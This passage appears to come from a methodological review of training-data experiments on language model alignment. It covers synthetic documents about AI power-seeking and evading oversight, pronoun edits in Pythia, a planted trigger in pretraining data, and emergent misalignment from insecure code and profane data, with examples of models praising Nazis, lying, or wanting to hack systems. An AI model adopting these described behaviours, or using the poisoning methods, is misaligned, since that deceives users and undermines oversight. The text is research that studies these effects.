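Tice and colleagues suggest that the explanation may be the one Li and colleagues gave for toxic text, that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for post-training to target. This is possible, but their post-training data was not well suited to targeting the behaviour they tested. Its safety examples mostly dealt with dangerous requests and toxicity, while the test is about deception, power-seeking and avoiding oversight.

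Even before post-training, the model with misaligned documents throughout became much less misaligned during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of misaligned documents stayed the same. The researchers found no obvious mistake in the set-up that would explain this. The drop may have the same cause as the surprisingly low rate of misalignment after post-training, or it may be peculiar to this run. The natural next step would be to repeat the run with a second seed.

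After post-training, the model trained with aligned documents was safer than the one trained with misaligned documents at every position tested, by 14 points when the documents came throughout training, 20 points when they came in midtraining and 31 points when they came at the end. The evidence that the depicted behaviour has an effect is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular effect relative to the baseline.

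### Stories about good AI

Tice and colleagues also tried fiction in two midtraining mixes, and both did far worse than the scenario documents. One had 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a kind and dependable AI, such as a companion for Huckleberry Finn. The other had 28,872 new stories about a virtuous character whose name was a special token that appeared nowhere else. They then told the model that it was this character.

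The researchers give several possible reasons. The scenario documents describe the same kinds of high-stakes decisions as the test questions. They also contain more information per token about what the AI does and why than novels do, since most of a novel's text is about plot, scenery and other characters. And a model of this size may be unable to apply lessons from gentle stories to questions about sabotage and shutdown.

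Document length also differs greatly between the mixes. The rewritten stories average about 169,000 tokens, the special-token stories 12,000, and the scenario documents roughly 740. Midtraining used sequences of 16,384 tokens, so an average rewritten story would span at least eleven sequences, and some of those may barely mention the AI. A fairer test of fiction would use short stories about the article-sourced scenarios. The scenario documents already include some science fiction, so the researchers could start by training on that part alone.

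The special-token character scored better than the unfiltered baseline, but every model in this experiment was trained on filtered data, and filtering alone lowered the rate. The right comparison is therefore the filtered model trained without stories, ideally also told that it is an unfamiliar character instead of an AI.

### The first version, and objections to filtering

The researchers released a first version of this work in December 2025, with a less informative design. Its misaligned arm used unfiltered data, but its aligned arm appears to have used filtered data in both pretraining and midtraining. The reported fall from 41% to 4% therefore combined the effect of removing text about AI with the effect of adding aligned documents. For the same reason, the two arms couldn't serve as controls for each other. Readers asked what adding aligned documents to unfiltered data would do. The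 later version includes that arm, and its rate of 9.2% shows that the documents were responsible for most of the fall.

In the first version, the researchers also fine-tuned their post-trained models on multiple-choice questions and Python problems. The unfiltered and misaligned models then seemed to return to their earlier misalignment, while the others stayed aligned. The pattern disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with more data and a somewhat different mix, and they concluded that it had been mostly noise. In the final version, the models' misalignment rates stayed near their post-training levels through 728 million tokens of such fine-tuning. The aligned documents did not protect against emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly bad examples. All four main models developed it after training on bad medical, financial or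 sports advice.

Readers also objected to filtering itself. One argued that it would probably make a model more aligned at first but cause other problems later, because the filter removes most of the text from which a model could learn whether an AI's actions are good or bad. A model that has never read about reward hacking (getting a high score in training without doing the task properly) may be less likely to try it. But if it does stumble on a trick that earns reward, it has no context for judging what it did, so the training may teach it something worse than the trick, and it is less likely to correct itself.

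The researchers replied that they did not expect to recommend filtering. They worried that a filtered model would reason badly about AI and so be less useful for safety research and for advising policymakers. They preferred to leave the text in and add good examples. Their experiments support that preference but don't test the objection, because no arm included reinforcement learning in which a model could discover such tricks.

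A more basic criticism was that the greatest danger doesn't come from imitation, since more power helps an agent pursue almost any goal, whether or not it has read about machines that seize power. If so, changing the training text might hide early warning signs without removing the underlying problem. A two-option test on a 6.9-billion-parameter model provides little evidence about this, since such a model hardly plans at all.

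Another reader suspected that the benefit came more from the documents' content than from their place in pretraining, and proposed adding them to an ordinary finished model. The runs that added documents after midtraining are close to this test. The reader seems to have been largely right about aligned documents, since adding half a billion tokens at the end gave 15.2% after post-training, close to the 13.2% from adding them throughout. The reader also thought that the similarity between the documents and the questions might explain much of the benefit. The textbook questions test this only partly, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them in the same format and about many of the same risks.

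### Later tests

The best check on that suspicion is a partial replication from March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* It tested the same synthetic documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. One arm trained on 340 million tokens of aligned documents, another trained on 340 million tokens of misaligned documents, and a third skipped this step. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

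On the original two-option questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. The gaps were smaller still on the textbook questions. On seven tests of chat behaviour, the aligned and misaligned arms usually scored about the same, though the aligned arm did better in a blackmail scenario and the misaligned arm did better on a test of concern for human well-being. On tests in which the models acted as agents, the three arms' average scores did not differ significantly.

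The chat results are also relevant to the missing neutral arm. Models trained on either set of documents scored at least as high as the baseline on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making alignment more salient, regardless of how the AI in them behaved. This is the shared effect t from the equations above. But the baseline skipped the extra training, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the documents' subject from the effect of training on more tokens. The models may also have become better at recognising tests, which OpenAI leaves for future work.

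In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) controlled for the extra tokens. They invented a setting in which a model assigns ships to trade routes, so that no web text would already have taught it how to behave. One arm trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, and a control arm on the same number of tokens of unrelated text. They then fine-tuned a model of about 110 billion parameters on 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit model chose profit 92% of the time.

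That effect was easy to undo. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured profit, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, but it still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. Questions about what models would do, like the two-option questions, could easily miss such a change.

The control arm also separated the effect of the documents from that of fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on choices that clearly followed five of the charter's seven rules, both the charter model and the control model obeyed those five almost perfectly. The documents mattered only for the two rules absent from fine-tuning, where they raised compliance from 19% to 53%. Baines and colleagues then replaced the documents that showed dispatchers following these two rules with the same number of tokens of general description, and the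 benefit shrank. Since the topic and the amount of text stayed the same, worked examples seem to account for part of the benefit. The scenario documents of Tice and colleagues contain many such examples, which is another reason to expect them to have a larger effect than general praise of well-behaved AI.

Comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning should also account for the number of tokens each method trains on. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model either on documents that associate AI with compassion for animals or on questions and answers with similar content. The document model scored 77% on their test of compassionate reasoning, and the question-and-answer model scored 40%. But the document model learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens and the question-and-answer model from 0.19 million, because fine-tuning normally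 trains a model on the answers alone. Brazilek and Tidmarsh therefore describe the result as a comparison of whole training methods. The document model's advantage disappeared after they fine-tuned the models on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples.

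## Editing documents in place during pretraining

Most of the experiments so far removed or added whole documents, and the researchers then had to correct the token count or the mix of topics. An in-place edit changes only the suspected words, so it disturbs both less. Both arms train on the same documents in the same order and at the same learning rate. If the new words take up as many tokens as the old ones, the batch boundaries also match exactly.

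The experimenter usually starts from a checkpoint saved partway through training. Write M for the checkpoint, D for the data that came next in the original run, D′ for the edited copy of that data, and F for the behaviour score. Then

effect of the edit = F(model trained from M on D′) − F(model trained from M on D).

The two models share all their training up to M, and after that they differ only in the edited words and their effects.

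### The Pythia pronoun experiment

An early example used Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The developers trained them all on the same public data in the same order, and released enough checkpoints and software for others to replay any part of training. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) restarted four of the models from a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end and repeated the last 7% of training with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also edited the last 63 billion tokens, or 21%.

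Two tests measured gender bias, which is a disposition. In the modified version of WinoBias, the model reads a sentence about two occupations and chooses whether "him" or "her" could stand for one of them. A score of 1 means the model always follows the stereotype, and 0.5 means no bias. The edit lowered the score at every size, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring stereotypes to going against them. The other test, CrowS-Pairs, measures how often a model gives a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two sentences. That share also fell, most clearly in the larger models, which had been more biased to begin with. The edit reduced performance on LAMBADA only slightly, so it did little general harm.

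Biderman and colleagues point out that comparing two different corpora would have introduced many other differences they couldn't control for. Their edit rules out differences in topic, length and order. But it only replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones, so the models read very few masculine pronouns at the end of training and may have come to prefer "her" in general. If "her" is the stereotyped answer to half the questions, a model that always answers "her" scores 0.5, the same as an unbiased one. Some of the drop could therefore have happened without changing what the model associates with each occupation. A general preference can't push the score below 0.5 on an evenly split test, though, so the result for the largest model would need another explanation. Changing pronouns only in documents that mention no occupation would show how much the general preference matters.

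The results also apply only to edits made late in training. The corpus had 207 billion tokens and training ran for 300 billion tokens, so the models were on their second pass and had already trained on every edited document with its original pronouns. The learning rate had fallen to about 11% of its peak. Both arms share these conditions, so the comparison is fair, but the same edit might have a larger or smaller effect earlier in training.

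### From test question to edited document

*Rewriting History* turns this kind of experiment into a general procedure. The researcher picks test questions on which the model shows the behaviour at some checkpoint, then searches the data from just before that checkpoint for documents that might be responsible, such as those that contain the same names as a question. After altering those documents, the researcher repeats the training from the previous checkpoint.

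The paper applies the procedure to gender bias in early checkpoints of two OLMo 2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. In its version of WinoBias, the model is given a sentence such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and must identify which person the pronoun refers to. The answer is an occupation, so a general preference for "she" can't produce it directly. The researchers kept the sentence pairs that the model answered correctly with the stereotyped pronoun and incorrectly with the other one. In documents mentioning those occupations, they changed every stereotyped pronoun to the opposite gender, feminine for some occupations and masculine for others. Bias fell in both directions and in both models. There is less evidence for the larger model, which had only 29 sentence pairs in one direction and 18 in the other.

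Even a careful edit of this kind also changes how common the edited words are. The paper measures this change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of data have the same token frequencies and 1 when they have no tokens in common. The table compares the pronoun edits with two of the paper's experiments on facts, which replaced whole documents. All four rows are for the 1-billion-parameter model.

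| Change to the data | Documents changed | Tokens changed | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine pronouns made feminine | 12.1% | 0.6% | 0.021 |
| Feminine pronouns made masculine | 7.1% | 0.7% | 0.010 |
| Documents naming both parts of a fact replaced | 4.7% | 8.5% | 0.017 |
| Documents naming either part replaced | 35.0% | 50.4% | 0.085 |

Making pronouns feminine altered 0.6% of tokens but shifted the overall frequencies more than replacing documents that made up 8.5% of tokens. This is because the pronoun edits all shift the frequencies in the same direction, while the differences between the original documents and their replacements mostly cancel out.

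The experiments on facts measure the model's knowledge of simple relations it had just learned, such as the capital of a country. To see whether the model learned them from documents naming both the country and its capital, the researchers replaced those documents with unrelated ones from the next part of the corpus. More than 96% of the replacements had exactly as many tokens as the originals, so the rest of the data barely shifted position. This form of token-matched replacement controls the order of the data far better than a random refill does.

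Accuracy on the target facts fell, while accuracy on other facts hardly changed, so the replacement had not just made the model worse overall. But accuracy on the target facts was still 31 to 67 percentage points above what the model would have scored by always giving the most common answer for each relation. The learning stopped completely only after replacing every document that named either part of a fact, which was 17% to 44% of documents. *Rewriting History* says that an edit can reveal a causal effect even when the edited property is not the only cause, as in its own experiments. The model might also have learned the facts from earlier data or by connecting several documents.

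The paper also has a topic-matched control, which most of the experiments in earlier sections lacked. The researchers replaced the documents with ones that expressed the same kind of relation but did not contain the pair of names in question. Accuracy fell about as much as it did with unrelated replacements. Losing text on the general subject therefore can't explain the drop, which seems to depend on the particular pair of names.

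### Identical runs still differ

Training twice from the same checkpoint on the same data in the same order does not give exactly the same model. *Rewriting History* attributes this to small variations that arise when many processors share the work. The researchers therefore repeated each run three or five times, including the runs on unedited data.

Those unedited repeats matter because of how the researchers chose the questions. In a further experiment with multiple-choice questions, they picked only questions that the original model had answered correctly, so its score on them was 100% by construction. Models retrained on the same unedited data scored only 78% to 90%. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the retrained 1-billion-parameter model scored 89.8%, and a model trained without the best-matching documents scored 48.3%. The effect of the replacement is about 42 points. Using the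 original model as the baseline would have given 52 points, because that model had answered some of the chosen questions correctly partly by luck.

### Random words are also a treatment

When the suspected words have no obvious substitute, replacing them with random ones may seem neutral. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) did this in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* to study in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. This is a capability, but the method could equally be used to study dispositions.

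They suspected that models learn this ability from parallel structures, which are pairs of phrases in a passage that follow a similar pattern, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and "infant mortality in 2013". They found these pairs by training a model for one step on the earlier phrase and measuring how much better it then predicted the last token of the later phrase. Where the improvement was largest, they replaced that token with a random one. They then continued training GPT-2 models of four sizes on the altered text.

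Damaging parallel structures in the training text with random tokens reduced in-context accuracy by an average of 51.1% relative to models trained on clean text. Control models, trained on text with the same number of random tokens in randomly chosen places, lost only 1.5%. After fine-tuning on the test tasks, the models trained on damaged parallel structures did about as well as the control models, so they could still do the tasks and had mainly become worse at learning them from a prompt.

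The control matches the amount of noise but probably not its force. A model turns raw scores, called logits, into probabilities. If z_v is the logit of token v, p_v is its probability and the training text has a random token r instead, then

∂(−log p_r)/∂z_v = p_v for every v other than r.

Training on the random token therefore pushes each other token's score down in proportion to the probability the model gave it. If a parallel phrase has made the right token 60% likely, training pushes its score down twelve times as hard as that of a token given 5%. This teaches the model that the pattern does not continue. Chen and colleagues chose random tokens because they wanted their models to unlearn such patterns, which the models had already learned to use. Skipping the tokens in training would not have achieved this.

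A better control in the same paper replaced tokens that were easier to predict from distant context but were not part of a parallel structure, and in-context accuracy fell by 17.5%. Perhaps a third of the original drop could therefore come from damage to long-range patterns of any kind, and the rest is better evidence for the effect of parallel structures in particular. The random noise may also have had an effect. With it, the second-largest model's average score rose from 38.6 to 42.6 points above chance, although that could be ordinary variation between runs.

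The experiment shows that contradicting these patterns can destroy an existing ability. It does not show whether a model trained from scratch without the patterns would fail to develop that ability. Rathi and Radford's loss masking, applied from the start of training, would come closer to answering that question.

### How much can be edited, and whether edits interfere

How large an edit must be to have an effect depends on what it contains. In the main training run of *Train Once, Answer All*, 0.01% of the data was enough to plant a trigger that disrupts the model's output, probably because ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger string.

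That run trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens with ten sets of changes at once. The comparison model had the same starting weights and, apart from the changes, the same batches. The changes affected 1.8% of tokens. The changed model's final prediction error was 2.6100, compared with 2.6088 for the comparison model, and its accuracy on 10,000 unrelated questions was 55.15%, compared with 55.51%. These differences are tiny, but about 70% of the changed tokens were ordinary text from the same corpus, so only about 0.5% of the training data was foreign to it.

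In the first ten training steps, shuffling the documents appeared to affect the training loss more than all ten changes did. This supports keeping documents in position, because a reshuffle alone can add more variation than the edit under study.

Making several edits in one run creates a new confound, because one edit may alter the result of another. Let Y_i(S) be the result of experiment i when the run includes the set of edits S. The paper calls the experiments independent if Y_i has the same distribution whether edit i is alone or accompanied by any of the others. To test this, the researchers took a checkpoint and trained it briefly on data in which one edit, j, replaced about 1% of the tokens. They then measured the results of all the experiments, which gives a table with entries

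Y_i({j}) − Y_i(∅).

Edit j interferes with another experiment i if it changes that experiment's result. The last row gives the results with all the edits applied together.

The researchers first tried the method where they expected interference, by training on the answers to standard benchmarks. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points, so the test can detect a real dependence. They found no significant interference for their ten experiments, although the method did not suit the one on verbatim memorisation.

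The test measures whether edit j changes result i by itself, so it can miss an edit that does nothing alone but blocks or strengthens another. Only the last row could reveal such effects, and several of them might cancel out there. The ten experiments also had quite separate targets, such as invented facts, mathematical problems and memorised strings. The paper advises care when two edits target similar behaviour, and dispositions are likely to overlap in this way. An edit meant to make a model more flattering might well also make it less honest, so it would be safer to test edits for flattery and honesty in separate runs.

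### Inserting reflections into documents

Inserting new text keeps the documents in order but makes some of them longer. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted text to teach a model values from the beginning of pretraining. A language model wrote short first-person comments judging documents' content by a written list of values called a constitution. The researchers inserted one comment into each of 51.4 million documents, about 10% of the corpus. Each comment followed a special marker that also introduces the assistant's answers in later training. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half was a random sample of harmless text. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added about 2.7 billion tokens to a corpus of 500 billion.

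After the same fine-tuning, the 3-billion-parameter model trained on reflections throughout pretraining scored higher than an ordinary model on a test of the constitution's rules. In moral dilemmas about AI behaviour that the training data did not target, it chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often.

The ordinary model received no filler text in place of the reflections, so the comparison controls for neither the added tokens nor the format. An extra 0.55% of text is unlikely to explain an 18-point gap, but the format could matter more. The fine-tuning answers also contained first-person reflections, a style that appeared throughout one model's pretraining but was new to the ordinary model. The improvement on the dilemmas depended on fine-tuning with answers in the matching style. Minder and colleagues think that such fine-tuning connects the assistant to values learned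 earlier, but familiarity with the format would produce a similar pattern.

Another arm, which controls for part of this, received the same reflections only in the last stage of pretraining. It did no better than the ordinary model on the dilemmas, so having seen the format before fine-tuning is not enough to improve performance on them. But the early and late reflections differ in more than timing, as do the early and late documents of Tice and colleagues. The late reflections arrived close together while the learning rate was falling, and the model processed about 55 billion tokens of annotated documents again as context for them.

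The closest controls for format come from smaller runs, in which models with 1.7 billion parameters were trained on 100 billion tokens. The researchers replaced the reflections with summaries in one run and with third-person reflections in another. Both models scored close to the ordinary one on the constitution test, so the gain there isn't explained by extra text alone, or by discussing values regardless of voice. But reflections hardly improved choices in the dilemmas at this size, so the larger model's 18-point result has no such control. That result also appears to come from a single seed. A good control at the larger size would be first-person comments on something neutral, such as a document's writing style.

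One result is hard to explain by format. The researchers removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then checked whether the model still cited that article. The ordinary model never did, because it could not have known the article existed. The model with early reflections cited the missing articles 21% as often as it did after fine-tuning with no examples removed, so it must have retained some of their content from pretraining. However, citing an article depends partly on knowledge, and a model can cite a rule without following it.

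The same paper also filtered data in place. One arm masked the loss on whole harmful documents, a method Rathi and Radford used on medical tokens, so its batches matched the ordinary model's exactly. This arm showed no improvement on the dilemmas comparable to the improvement from the early reflections.

### Factors that no local edit can change

An edit can isolate a factor only if the factor appears in specific words or formatting, such as pronouns or bold text. Researchers have removed bold formatting from fine-tuning data without changing the wording. Facts are harder to isolate. *Rewriting History* had to replace up to 44% of the documents in a stretch of training to stop a model from learning a few hundred simple relations.

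A worldview is even harder to edit in place. A cynical account of politics may use much the same vocabulary as a hopeful one but differ in which events it includes, whom it quotes and what it leaves unexplained. Changing a few adjectives would leave most of that in place, so the article might still read as cynical, with adjectives that don't fit. Genre has the same problem, because turning a thriller into a news report means changing nearly every sentence, and usually the length as well. Rewriting that much introduces the confounds that Maini and colleagues met when they turned harmful web pages into conversations. For such factors, experimenters have to go back to replacing whole documents and match the replacements to the originals as closely as they can.

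## Adding insecure code and matched control data

Researchers who can't isolate a factor by changing a few words can instead build two sets of training data that differ in that factor and little else. This is easiest in fine-tuning, because a few thousand examples are enough to change how a model behaves. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, to write insecure code. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The original model could presumably have written such answers too but almost never did, so fine-tuning changed the model's disposition.

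### Three sets of code

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original training sets and reuses them on newer models. The insecure set has about 6,000 requests for Python code, and every answer contains a security flaw that the user didn't ask for and the assistant doesn't mention. In the secure set, the same requests receive secure code. In the educational set, the answers are the same insecure code, but the user requests it for a legitimate purpose, such as a lesson on secure coding.

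Betley and colleagues tested their models with eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

| Training set | User's request | Answer | Misaligned answers (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | A coding task | Insecure code | 20% |
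| Secure | The same task | Secure code | Near zero |
| Educational | The task, with a request for insecure code for a legitimate purpose | The same insecure code | Near zero |

The secure set rules out fine-tuning itself and code as a topic as the cause. If training on thousands of coding examples made a model forget how to behave in conversation, the secure set would have done the same damage. The remaining possible causes are the insecurity of the code and anything that tends to accompany it, such as shorter answers with fewer checks.

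The educational set shows that the text of the insecure code isn't enough to cause the damage. Its answers match the insecure set's word for word, and only the user's messages differ. Betley and colleagues suggested that insecure code in a lesson doesn't imply bad intentions, whereas giving it to an unsuspecting user does. The comparison supports the claim that the damage comes from answers that harm a user who didn't ask for them. Without the educational set, the natural conclusion would have been that flawed code itself corrupts models.

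### Doubts about the educational control

The educational requests also make the insecure answers easier to predict, because they ask for vulnerable code, so a model may learn less from each example. But *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained on the educational set wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the insecure set. The training was evidently strong enough to teach the coding habit, so weaker training probably doesn't explain the lack of misalignment.

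Models trained on the educational set also had some hidden misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues added wording like that of the educational set to the test questions, saying that the user was preparing materials for a class. GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational set then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while those trained on secure code stayed near zero. For GPT-4o models trained on the educational set, the rate was only 0.3%. *Inoculation Prompting* also elicited some misalignment with a single sentence about teaching a cybersecurity class.

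The fairest comparison tests models trained on either insecure set with the same classroom wording. In another of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments on GPT-4.1, the rate under that wording was 64.1% for models trained on the insecure set and 8.0% for those trained on the educational set. Three of the eight questions account for nearly all of the 8.0%. An explicit request therefore seems to prevent most of the effect, though it would have seemed to prevent all of it if the models had been tested only with ordinary questions.

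The classroom wording might also prevent misalignment for a reason unrelated to consent. To test this, an experimenter could have the user mention a class but ask for ordinary code, and have the assistant insert the flaws without saying so. If misalignment returned, that would mean the request for flaws had been preventing it.

### How large and how common the effect is

The 20% figure comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. Choosing the questions this way exaggerates the effect, but it can't easily explain why the control models scored near zero on the same eight questions.

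Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on secure and insecure code. They had each model complete 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and a grader scored the completions from 0 to 10. They defined emergent misalignment as the difference between the models trained on insecure code and those trained on secure code, because even secure code made some models less aligned. If they had compared the models trained on insecure code with the original models, they would have wrongly attributed that effect to the security flaws too.

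The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were the only open models that showed it with both random seeds. Both have more than 200 billion parameters. Three other open models showed a significant difference with one seed but not the other, so a researcher who ran each model once could have reached either conclusion. Larger models tended to show a larger effect (r = 0.67), although that estimate is based on only 13 models.

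The difference in alignment also depended on the length of training. After 8 of about 40 steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the insecure coding habit but was not significantly less aligned than its secure counterpart. By the end, the gap was 3.1 points with one seed and 4.4 with the other. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the misalignment comes from training past the point where the task is learned. The non-significant gap at step 8 doesn't prove that there was none, but two matched datasets can appear equivalent or very different depending on when the experimenter stops training.

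### The same content as advice or code

Earlier work had found that bad medical or financial advice causes more emergent misalignment than insecure code does. This difference could be partly due to format, because the advice is conversational, like the test questions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents the same content in both formats. In one conversational example, the assistant says it loves out-of-tune recorder solos. In the code version, it writes a function that returns the same sentence.

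The code versions caused much less misalignment, with an average drop of 52.5%. Format can therefore account for a large difference between datasets whose content is equally bad. But the recasting sometimes changed more than format. In the example given of insecure code turned into advice, the assistant also assures the user that the flaw is fine. This explicit falsehood, which the code alone doesn't contain, could make the advice version more harmful.

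Li, Dai and colleagues also found that models misbehaved more on questions whose internal representation in the original model was close to that of the training data. The average rank correlation between distance and misbehaviour was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. For the advice datasets, the nearer questions were also more open-ended, which gives a model more opportunity to say something bad. This was not true for the insecure code data, so open-endedness can't explain the correlation there.

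### Crude, profane and odd-taste data

Insecure code is not offensive to read, and the educational control holds its style fixed, but style could still matter in other datasets. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, a hobbyist's forum post from 2025, tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1-nano on 200 harmless, correct answers with a scatological theme. For example, when asked how a farmer might improve a crop, the assistant suggests manure. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers much more often than the original model. It occasionally said it wanted to hack government systems or told users to mix household cleaning products.

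The author later added a control that paired the same questions with ordinary answers, also written by Claude. Fine-tuning on this control produced less harm, so the questions and fine-tuning in general don't explain the result. The control was needed because harmless fine-tuning can produce 1% to 2% misalignment on these questions, as Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, noted in the comments.

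The control was still imperfectly matched, because the scatological answers started with a higher training loss than the ordinary ones. A loss of L nats corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−L) per token. The scatological answers started at about 6 nats, or a probability of 1 in 400, and the ordinary ones at about 3 nats, or 1 in 20. Both ended near 1 nat, so training on the scatological answers had to change the model more, and a larger change of any kind might do more damage.

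Two other results make that explanation less likely. A commenter rewrote the scatological answers in mystical language, so that excrement on a pavement became "the same awareness that appears as the walker". This set started at about 7 nats but caused less misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues provide better evidence. They sorted wrong answers to trivia questions by the probability DeepSeek-V3.1 assigned to each, then trained the model on five sets, from the most to the least probable. Without a training prompt that excused the lies, misalignment was between 17.9% and 24.9% for every set and tended to fall slightly as the answers became less probable. They measured misalignment with a prompt that described the trivia game, so the result may not hold for ordinary questions.

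Anders Woodruff ran a similar control in 2025 with aesthetic preferences. Fine-tuning models on unpopular preferences caused emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning them on popular ones didn't, so stating a preference can't be the cause. The unpopular preferences were both stranger and less likely to please the listener, however, and the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered. A commenter on the scatological experiment suggested that models may represent normal and aligned behaviour in overlapping ways, so that pushing a model towards anything abnormal also makes it somewhat misaligned, but doubted that this was the main reason insecure code causes misalignment.

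The best-matched test of style is *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, another forum post from 2025. Its author had Llama 3.1 8B describe topics from Wikipedia, then had a model rewrite the answers with frequent swearing but the same facts. That model and a second one checked the rewrites for added hostility or speculation, and the author kept only the roughly 2,000 that passed both checks. The control model trained on the original polite answers, including those whose profane versions had failed, so it had more examples.

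Automatic grading greatly exaggerated the effect in this comparison. The usual grader gave 10 out of 100 to a friendly and mostly accurate description of a seed vault, apparently just because it contained swearing. The author changed the grader and told it to ignore profanity, which reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The author then read the 75 answers with the worst scores and judged 10 to be clearly malicious and 2 merely selfish. The other 63 were mostly rude, strange or incoherent. The control model gave no malicious answers, so a small effect remained.

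The profane model's answers also differed in kind from those of models trained on insecure code. The author describes its character as that of a person who swears a lot, and found that even its harmful answers were more like ordinary human nastiness than cartoonish evil. In *megasilverfist's shortform*, the same author later reported that the internal changes behind emergent misalignment fall into several distinct clusters.

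Li, Dai and colleagues found something similar by extracting from each model the direction in its internal activity that best separated misaligned from aligned answers. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In one model, the similarity was 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. Models can therefore get the same score on eight questions because of different internal changes, and a control that identifies the cause of misalignment for insecure code doesn't identify it for profanity.

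### Human documents and model-written answers

Language models wrote almost all the datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, asked whether ordinary human writing could cause it too. They first fine-tuned four open models on bad medical, legal or security advice, and on good advice in the same fields as a control. The bad advice produced misalignment rates of 17% to 35%, and the good advice at most 0.42%.

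They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many features, to find what differed between the two. Bad advice strengthened features linked to sarcasm, manipulation and villainous characters. Directly amplifying some of these features made well-behaved models misaligned. The researchers searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most, and found stories about villains, accounts of domination and a lot of sarcastic commentary.

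To see whether such documents cause misalignment, they made two versions of the training data. For the human-written version, one model wrote a matching question for each document, and another model cleaned up the document while preserving its content and tone. For the model-written version, GPT-4o-mini used each document only as inspiration for a new question and answer. Each version had a control based on random web documents. The table gives results for 1,000 examples at the higher learning rate.

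| Training data | Gemma 2 9B, misaligned | Gemma 2 9B, incoherent | Gemma 3 27B, misaligned | Gemma 3 27B, incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, selected documents | 2.3% | 73.3% | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Human-written, random documents | 3.8% | 66.3% | 1.7% | 37.1% |
| Model-written, from selected documents | 6.3% | 16.3% | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| Model-written, from random documents | 3.8% | 9.2% | 4.0% | 8.8% |

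The human-written documents mostly made the models incoherent. Lowering the learning rate and halving the number of examples kept both Gemma models coherent over 90% of the time, but then under 1% of their answers were misaligned. The model-written pairs caused more misalignment and far less incoherence. Dark subject matter alone is therefore not enough to produce coherent misalignment with this training method.

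The misalignment rates make the comparison look clearer than it is, because an incoherent answer can't count as misaligned. Among coherent answers, 8.6% were misaligned when Gemma 2 was trained on the selected human-written documents, and 7.5% when it was trained on model-written pairs. For Gemma 3, the figures were 6.7% and 11.5%. But training Gemma 2 on random human-written documents gave 11.1%, so the apparent misalignment in that model may just be bad answers from a damaged model.

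Content did matter when the format and author were the same. With results pooled across the two models and two learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high with pairs from selected documents as with pairs from random ones. Vetter and colleagues warn that their test treats answers from one model as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. They also picked the selected pairs for high misalignment scores, so the comparison shows that harmful content matters, but not that the features were a good way to find it.

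They conclude that content explains most of the effect. The Gemma 3 results fit that conclusion, but in Gemma 2, pairs from random documents caused 60% as much misalignment as pairs from selected ones. The Gemma 2 result doesn't show that model-written questions and answers are harmful in themselves, because the good advice in the first experiment was also written by a model in the same format, and it did almost no damage.

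As Vetter and colleagues say, the experiment can't separate format from authorship, because the human texts were web pages and the model-written texts were direct answers. Human-written answers to real questions, perhaps from forums where people give each other bad advice, would separate the two, as would model-written web pages on the same dark subjects. The synthetic documents of Tice and colleagues suggest that a question-and-answer format isn't always necessary, but they came earlier in training and described AI systems directly.

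### Length and uniformity

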